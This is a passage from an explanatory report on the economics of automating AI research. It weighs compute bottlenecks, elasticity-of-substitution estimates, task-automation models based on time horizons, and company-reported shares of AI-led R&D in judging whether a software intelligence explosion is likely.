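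Their explanation is that ten separate teams produce ten results to choose from, while one large team produces a single result. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5 and the best of a thousand 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so the gains from picking the best attempt grow more slowly than any constant λ above zero would imply. The gains grow much faster if research has rare, very valuable ideas. If an idea ten times as valuable is a hundred times as rare, a hundred times as many attempts will produce a best idea about ten times as valuable, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

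Several groups have used the NanoGPT speedrun to study automated research, either shortly before Trammell's essay or since, but for other purposes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares 18 models, rather than teams of different sizes, across 153 runs of up to eight days each. METR (2026) proposed using the contest's record history to compare the contributions of people and AI agents. In July, METR estimated very roughly that each further 1 per cent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. That figure measures how hard the problem has become, not how well people can divide it.

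*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* may contain the closest published test to the one Trammell proposes. In it, agents improved the training of a similarly small language model. Four independent agents did no better than one on that task, but did 21 per cent better on a programming-contest problem. Four agents are too few to show where a ceiling might be for thousands, and nobody has yet measured how fast better tools would raise that ceiling.

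## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments limits faster research

Even perfectly coordinated AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the results. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has, but it doesn't provide more chips for their experiments. Forethought counts the shortage of chips for experiments as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the months it can take to train each new model.

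AI companies already spend most of their computing budget for research and development on work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs behind released models took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion in OpenAI's budget in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs took about 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million and 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest paid for experiments of all sizes, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably somewhat smaller than their share of spending. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on running its models for users.

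Automated researchers would need chips to run on, and so would their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will use 35 per cent of its computing power for experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent for running the AI researchers.

### A formula with a ceiling

How much a fixed supply of chips slows research depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A taxi company needs one driver for each car, so extra drivers are useless without extra cars, and σ is zero. Two brands of petrol can replace each other almost perfectly, so σ is very high. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

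The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input a company uses:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour at the start.

Suppose L grows without limit while K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only α inside the brackets, so Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, for ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, for ρ = −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses both values of ρ. At −0.2, no number of AI researchers, however clever, could make software improve more than about 32 times as fast as today, and at −0.4 the limit is about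 six times.

The table gives the pace of progress for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and equal weights.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
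| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first four rows are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but differ more than a hundredfold with a million times the labour. So research today provides little evidence about which row is right.

The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute. Leading companies spend more on research compute than on researchers, which suggests that this weight should be more than half. If it is two-thirds, the ceiling of 32 falls to 7.6 and the ceiling of 5.7 falls to 2.8.

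Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula inside the Jones equation to find when progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the return to research r only has to exceed 1, the same condition as when compute plays no part. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour has to exceed 1, so r must be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights. Forethought assumed σ = 1 in its main report, so it halved its range for r. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and progress can accelerate forever only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

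### Epoch AI's comparison with manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses evidence from other industries to argue that σ is probably too low for a software intelligence explosion:

1. Improving AI software takes experiments as well as ideas.
2. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips does not.
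3. In other industries, one input often cannot easily replace another. In American manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, according to a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval.
4. AI research is probably similar.
5. So a shortage of compute would end the acceleration before software had become ten times as efficient.

Forethought was unsure how Epoch AI arrived at the tenfold figure, but a rough calculation comes close. At nearly six times the pace of early 2025, the first doubling of software efficiency would take about one month instead of six. If research is already at its ceiling, adding AI researchers doesn't speed it up, and each further doubling takes longer because ideas get harder to find. With r = 1.2 and λ = 1, each takes 1.78 times as long as the last. Software then becomes ten times as efficient in about seven months, but a hundred times as efficient only after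 almost five years. With a ceiling of 32 instead, the hundredfold improvement takes about eleven months.

Epoch AI also points out that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that better hardware may let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which then make software more efficient. But the same investment boom paid for more chips and more researchers, so the similar growth rates don't show which produced the progress.

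Epoch AI also notes that programming tools have automated much of the work in research without dramatically accelerating it. This fits a low σ, although it mostly concerns how well some research tasks can replace others. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low-quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research. It treats a software intelligence explosion as unlikely until better evidence appears.

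### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI research instead of relying on the comparison with manufacturing. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They infer σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose that computation becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 1, a company that wants the most research for its money will use twice as much compute per researcher and spend the same share of its budget on compute as before. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much and compute's share will rise. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.41 times as much and the share will fall. In general,

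ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. Plotting the left side against ln(w/p) should give a line with slope σ.

The price of computation fell steeply relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose even more steeply. The slope relating the two is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

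However, AI models also grew enormously between 2014 and 2024. An experiment that was large enough to be informative in 2014 may reveal little about a model thousands of times bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version that replaces computation with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs a hundred times as much. If more thinking could easily replace such experiments, companies would have moved their money from compute to staff. They kept buying compute, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, research would be like the taxi company, and more AI researchers would achieve nothing without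 more large experiments.

The table shows both versions with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with computation as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |
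| Price of compute adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate in the last row, 0.89, is below 1, unlike the others, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar. The adjustment counts an experiment as cheaper when better algorithms let it use less computation. This makes the price of experiments fall even further than the price of chips, so the same growth in compute looks like a weaker response to falling prices. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of around 330 times today's pace. The estimate's standard error is 0.10, so the data are also compatible with a σ of 1, which implies no ceiling.

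The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. It therefore builds in part of the finding that companies kept paying for such experiments as they became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version of their analysis in particular could be badly wrong.

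The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research" in its accounts, and much of the training money probably paid for experiments. If final runs take only a tenth of the total, everything else takes nine times as much as the final runs, not a third as much. An error of the same size in every year would not affect σ, which depends only on changes. But the ratio may well have changed over the ten years as companies grew from small research groups into large businesses.

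The headcounts include sales and office staff. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some companies used. They also treat all researchers as alike, so the data can't show what would happen if researchers became much faster or more able.

One argument for the version with near-frontier experiments, despite its problems, is that taking the size of training runs into account drastically changed the estimate. That should not have happened if computation alone were the right input. Both versions could still be wrong in different ways.

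### Smaller and better experiments

Forethought accepts that compute could limit an explosion but thinks that comparisons with other industries overstate the limit. It cites economic estimates of ρ from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. These estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio of AI researchers to chips by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over a range that wide.

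Estimates also tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods. A factory that doubles its workforce can't do much with the extra workers next month, but in ten years it may have changed its production methods to make use of them. Forethought suggests that millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They could plan the changes that quickly, but they would still have to run experiments to find out whether the new methods worked.

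Manufacturing data also provide little evidence about the effect of better workers. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. The gain may be that large because better researchers waste fewer experiments, but eight guesses about a situation the researchers have never seen are weak evidence.

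Forethought's most direct reply is that researchers can learn more from the same chips. They can test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully, make the code faster and stop unpromising runs early. For example, a company that tests 100 ideas for 100 chip-days each uses 10,000 chip-days. If it stops the worst 90 after ten chip-days each, it uses only 1,900, so it can test about five times as many ideas with the same chips. This works only if the first ten chip-days usually show which ideas are worth continuing. Because of such possibilities, Forethought judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

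Better algorithms can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a new method trains a model of the same ability with half the computation, a company can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that those models keep growing. Forethought replies that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. But the number of researchers also grew, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

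The dispute therefore depends largely on how far small experiments can replace large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size can do a thousand times as many useful ones. If this ability stays fixed, the ceiling remains, but AI researchers who kept getting better at it would keep raising the ceiling. However, small experiments can mislead when a method's advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's does.

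Forethought adds that research needs only one way around the shortage. If architecture research runs out of compute, progress might continue through better tools around existing models, or through data those models generate. These alternatives also use compute, so how much each one helps depends on how much it needs per unit of progress.

Overall, Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. It says the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown more than about a thousandfold. But in the table above, a σ of 1 already gives three times the speed of a σ of 0.83 when labour has grown a thousandfold.

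It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, taking account of compute bottlenecks. It defines an explosion here as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, which equals about five years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. In the rough calculation with r = 1.2, even unlimited labour produced only about a hundredfold gain in a year at σ = 0.83. An explosion this large would need a σ closer to 1, much higher returns to research, or experiments that need less compute as software improves.

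### Slower staff or fewer chips

Both sides lack good data, so they have turned to thought experiments about imagined companies. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three with the same total computation but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
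| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | A normal mixture | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imaginary company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they can do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves with a smaller, slower staff. They argue that if shrinking and slowing the staff hurts progress that much, enlarging it and speeding it up should help about as much. They expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

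The weak point is the assumption that gaining and losing labour have similar effects. When σ is below 1, the constant-elasticity formula predicts that losing labour slows research more than gaining it speeds research up. If compute and labour have equal weights and σ = 0.71, losing a factor of 250 in labour (50 times the speed multiplied by five times the staff) makes progress 57 times slower, but gaining the same factor makes it only 4.4 times faster. At σ = 0.83, the figures are 33 and 7.7. They are equal only at σ = 1, where both are about 16.

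Greenblatt and Lifland assume that larger teams duplicate more work, which is why they make SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. They also acknowledge that a week may be too short to start a project properly. But they ask why the returns to labour should fall sharply at exactly the level of today's researchers. They imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and might also believe, wrongly, that faster researchers would hardly help.

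One answer is that a company can tell whether it is short of labour or computing power. The hypothetical SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each employee and one week to use them, so its staff would not ask for more chips. Researchers at real AI companies do ask for more, which suggests that a shortage of computing power for experiments already holds them back. These companies also pay very high salaries for talent, so labour is scarce too. This evidence supports giving both inputs substantial weight today, but it does not show how quickly the value of extra labour would fall.

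In a matching thought experiment, a company has today's researchers, but its only computer is a person with an abacus. If σ is 0.71 and the two inputs have equal weight, the formula implies that even unlimited computing power would make the company's research only about six times as fast, which is absurd. A defender of the formula can reply that equal weights would be wrong for that company, because its researchers would obviously be waiting for the abacus. Less extreme cuts in computing power are more informative. One informal guess, based partly on poll questions, is that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would progress about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted.

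Greenblatt and Lifland point out that AI researchers have over ten million times as much compute as in 2012, the year of AlexNet, a program that made neural networks the standard method for recognising images. The number of researchers has grown far less. If labour and raw computation were strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, labour should by now be the scarce input, and companies should want few additional chips. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. Part of that money pays for serving users. A company that needs experiments near the size of its largest models would also keep buying chips as its models grew, so this history is stronger evidence against the claim that labour and raw computation are strong complements than against the claim that a shortage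 of large experiments limits research.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The constant-elasticity formula describes how much research a given amount of labour and compute yields at one time. Acceleration also depends on how progress changes those inputs. If doubling software quality lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and experiments on the same chips, both inputs double. Research then doubles too, whatever the value of σ, and acceleration again requires only that r exceeds 1.

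An alternative model drops the constant-elasticity formula and gives each effect its own exponent in the Jones equation. Suppose that doubling the level of software A multiplies research output by 2^a through cheaper experiments and by 2^b through more effective AI researchers, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides the growth rate by 2^β. With hardware fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to

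A^(a + b − β)

and progress accelerates if a + b is greater than β. For illustration, if a is 0.3, b is 0.4 and β is 0.6, growth becomes about 7 per cent faster with each doubling of software. If experiments never got cheaper, a would be zero and growth would become about 13 per cent slower with each doubling.

Nobody has measured b, and there is no good historical comparison, because discoveries in other fields have not improved the researchers themselves in this way. The model also has no ceiling, because it multiplies the contributions of labour and compute, as the constant-elasticity formula does when σ is 1. It therefore can't settle Epoch AI's objection, because it assumes an answer to it.

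Keeping the constant-elasticity formula within the growth equation avoids that assumption. If σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines the pace of progress. Running AI researchers mostly means generating text, while many experiments consist of training models, so better software may not reduce the computing power needed for each at the same rate. If each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers but allows only 1.41 times as many experiments, r eventually has to exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating.

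Reducing the computing power that experiments need also helps less if a company uses every gain in efficiency to make its largest model more capable, because experiments near that model's size then grow as well. The company could instead stop enlarging its best model for a while. One suggestion in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is that AutomatedCorp could develop a model with about a thousandth of the training computation it could otherwise use. This would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate, which the company could make up in under three months if it worked 20 times as fast.

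Some methods may be impossible to discover through small experiments. Another participant doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to tool use or to training models to reason at length, because models that small are not capable enough to learn these skills. A thousandfold reduction from today's largest models would still leave a model far bigger than GPT-2, but the next important method might need an even larger one.

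## Estimates of the whole feedback loop in AI research

In the Jones equation, research effort is a single number, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible. A thousand students could clean data and run tests faster than Radford, but perhaps no number of them would have picked the same ideas to test.

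The same doubt applies to copies of an AI system. In July 2026 METR compared an AI agent with the people who compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, and a better model might get further before it stalls. Still, we would expect this result if a given system cannot find some improvements, however many attempts it makes.

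### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. He uses "capability" to mean only the share of research tasks that AI can do, written α. Efficiency is how much output AI produces per unit of computation on those tasks. If a model starts writing better code with the same amount of computation, he counts that as a gain in efficiency. He still assumes that more work can make up for worse work within a single task, but no longer assumes this for research as a whole.

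Research needs all of its tasks, and output from one can only partly replace output from another. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy. Nobody has measured σ for AI research.

Suppose that AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited quantity. People then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, and L researchers can produce at most

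L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With half the tasks automated, there are twice as many people for each remaining task. If output from one task could not replace output from another (σ = 0), research would go twice as fast. At σ = 0.61, plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others, which raises the exponent to about 2.56 and the limit to 2^2.56, or about 6 times the original pace. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated, the limit is 10^2.56, or about 370 times the original pace.

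In practice, AI labour is limited because a company has a fixed number of chips to run it on. The table applies his formula to different amounts of AI labour, measured by how many human researchers it equals on the tasks it can do. It shows research output as a multiple of what the people could produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person | Unlimited |
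|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, multiplying the number of AI researchers by a hundred raises output from 4.3 to 5.8. When there are only ten AI researchers per person, raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 per cent does not raise output, because the company is already using its whole workforce and new abilities only spread the same computation over more tasks.

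A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement. Tadepalli gives each its own return to research. The efficiency return is the r of the earlier growth models. The capability return is how many times the human limit doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the lower of the two returns, which has to be above 1.

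In this model, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate forever if the share shrinks fast enough. This condition is easier to test today than one that requires full automation, because it depends on how fast automation is advancing.

### From time horizons to automated work

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete, to estimate how fast the automated share of these tasks is growing.

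METR collects tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and pays skilled people to do many of them under the same conditions as the AI. The length of a task is the typical time taken by the people who succeed. METR then runs AI models on the tasks and fits a curve to each model's results to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The horizon measures the time people take, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner.

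*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the longest horizon rose from about six hours in 2025 (GPT-5.2) to about 12 hours in 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over 2019–2025 and has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

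To turn a horizon into a share of research work, Tadepalli makes four assumptions:

1. The time a task takes a person measures how difficult it is for AI.
2. AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
3. A task counts in proportion to the hours it takes people, so one eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks.
4. Above four hours, every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work that is left.

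The fraction in the fourth assumption is 1 − 2^(−k), where k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. He estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work.

In the tasks he uses, 74 per cent of the working hours are in tasks longer than four hours. On the fitted curve, a horizon of eight hours would leave about 30 per cent of the work to people, and one of 16 hours would leave 12 per cent. Taken literally, the curve implies that AI could already do nearly nine-tenths of AI research, far more than any company claims. His result depends only on how fast the share left to people shrinks, so the curve could greatly overstate how much AI can do without affecting it, provided that tasks become rarer with length at the same rate in real research as in METR's collection.

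That is a large assumption, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring and need little background knowledge, whereas a researcher may spend months working out what the goal should be. The estimate of k also depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If he fits the curve from one hour upwards, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. Data on issues that experienced programmers fixed in their own software give a k of 1.87, which means each doubling automates about 73 per cent.

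He also adjusts for growth in training computation. Horizons have grown partly because companies trained models with more computation, but computation would stop growing in an explosion driven by software alone. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to better software.

### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

Tadepalli expresses each trend as a continuous growth rate per year. Efficiency grows at 0.92, which means it improves about 2.5-fold a year. The research staff of leading companies grows at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, and time horizons grow at 1.93, or nearly sevenfold. The two returns are then

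efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.39 is 1 − σ. The capability return is 3.45 before rounding. Both estimated returns are above 1, but the 95 per cent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either condition could fail.

To see how often both conditions hold, he drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The typical capability return in these draws was 2.01, lower than the 3.45 from his main values, because his main values for k and σ are both towards the favourable end of the ranges he drew from.

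The 49 per cent is the share of sampled inputs that led to an explosion, not the probability that one will happen. He chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data are also noisy, describe the past and cover different periods. Staff growth is measured mostly since late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

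The model also leaves out factors that could change the answer in either direction. It counts only the computation that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot slow progress in the model. It also cannot describe fully automated research. It treats an AI with better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue as only more efficient at that task, although such judgement might change the course of the research.

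Whether the simulation produces an explosion depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Even this probably understates how much depends on efficiency. Tadepalli averages four published growth rates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. But he sets the spread of his simulated values by averaging the four sources' error margins, which leaves out the disagreement between the sources. His range therefore runs from 0.42 to 2.02, and his simulations almost never include the lowest of the four estimates, which would put the efficiency return at only about 0.1.

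With returns this close to 1, the length of the first doubling again matters more than whether the returns are above or below 1. If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take a little over eight months at a return of 1.07 and a little over ten months at 0.99, the typical value of the lower return in the simulation.

### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same feedback as a loop with three links. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, and progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the three is above 1:

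return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a single scale. Historically, a tenfold increase in training computation has come with a gain of about 15 points, and a doubling with about 4.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in computation would, which makes the middle elasticity 6.5. They also assume that the return to research is 1, so the remaining elasticity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

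With a return to research of 1, keeping up the pace takes twice as much research effort for every doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, so each extra point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort.

One rough comparison starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming tool, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

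Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, because it comes from the staff themselves and people's work is only part of what research needs. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times as strong.

But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.4 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times. The recent gain would be about 13 per cent per point, not far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

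The threshold also depends on the return to research. If that return is 1.89, the highest central estimate for language models, each point must add only 8 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent is enough. If the return is 0.37, the lowest value consistent with published rates of algorithmic progress, each point must add 42 per cent. The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends as much on this uncertain return as on the staff survey.

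Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate how much capability adds to research effort, based on what companies spend. Older data on how training can replace computation at answer time suggest that one more point on the index is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI. The effect on total research effort is smaller, because copies are only part of the budget. If running AI researchers takes a tenth of the budget, one point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. For one point to add 15 per cent, running AI researchers would have to take half the budget if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, or all of it if a point is worth 15 per cent more.

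No company has published the share of its research computing that it uses to run coding models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start of that period. It could now be large.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration in a METR research note as very loose and meant as a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but do not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

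### Where the two models agree and differ

Both models build on the Jones equation and put the return to research close to 1. Automating research does not guarantee an explosion in either model, but an acceleration can begin while people are still needed. Both models also lack good data on how fast efficiency improves inside AI companies.

Their conclusions sound different partly because they answer different questions. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now. The loop could be too weak while AI does only a small share of the work and become strong enough as that share grows.

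The two models also combine the evidence differently. In the three-link model, a strong link can make up for a weak one. If the return to research were half as high, the loop would still close if each point added 31 per cent to research effort rather than 15. In the two-condition model, halving the efficiency return to about 0.53 rules out an explosion, however fast AI learns new tasks.

"Efficiency" also means different things in the two models. For Tadepalli, it is mainly the computation needed to run a model on a task, because that determines how many AI researchers a company has. In the main model of Cunningham and colleagues, it is the computation needed to train a model to a given level. In an appendix, they add a second loop based on reductions in the computation needed to run a model. The two loops together can be self-sustaining even if neither would be alone, but Cunningham and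 colleagues take METR's speedrun result as a sign that the second loop is still weak.

In the two-condition model, the most useful figure is therefore how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls. In the three-link model, the least certain figure is how much a better AI adds to research. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning older and newer AI models to similar research teams.

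### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their own systems do. The most detailed come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures the public could use to follow AI development inside companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated its work on a scale from Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

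The table sets this beside other figures, most of which Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research and development that AI leads | Anthropic, from internal work records | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
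| Productivity with Claude | Anthropic's staff, in a survey | About 4 times |
| Productivity with AI | Technical workers, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Research decisions on which AI beat people | Anthropic | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Share of research computing used to run coding models | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

OpenAI also said in September 2026 that its systems regularly did research tasks that would have taken its staff days to complete, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

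Anthropic's index is a rough check on the estimate from time horizons. If work that Claude leads counts as automated, the share left to people fell from over 99 to 74 per cent in six months, a continuous rate of about 0.6 a year. That exceeds the rate the capability condition requires, which is 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.34. But if better software accounts for only 46 per cent of the change, as with time horizons, it contributes just under 0.3 a year, which is slightly too slow. The index therefore supports the capability condition much less than METR's task lengths do. However, it covers only six months, and it measures how Anthropic uses Claude, not everything Claude could do.

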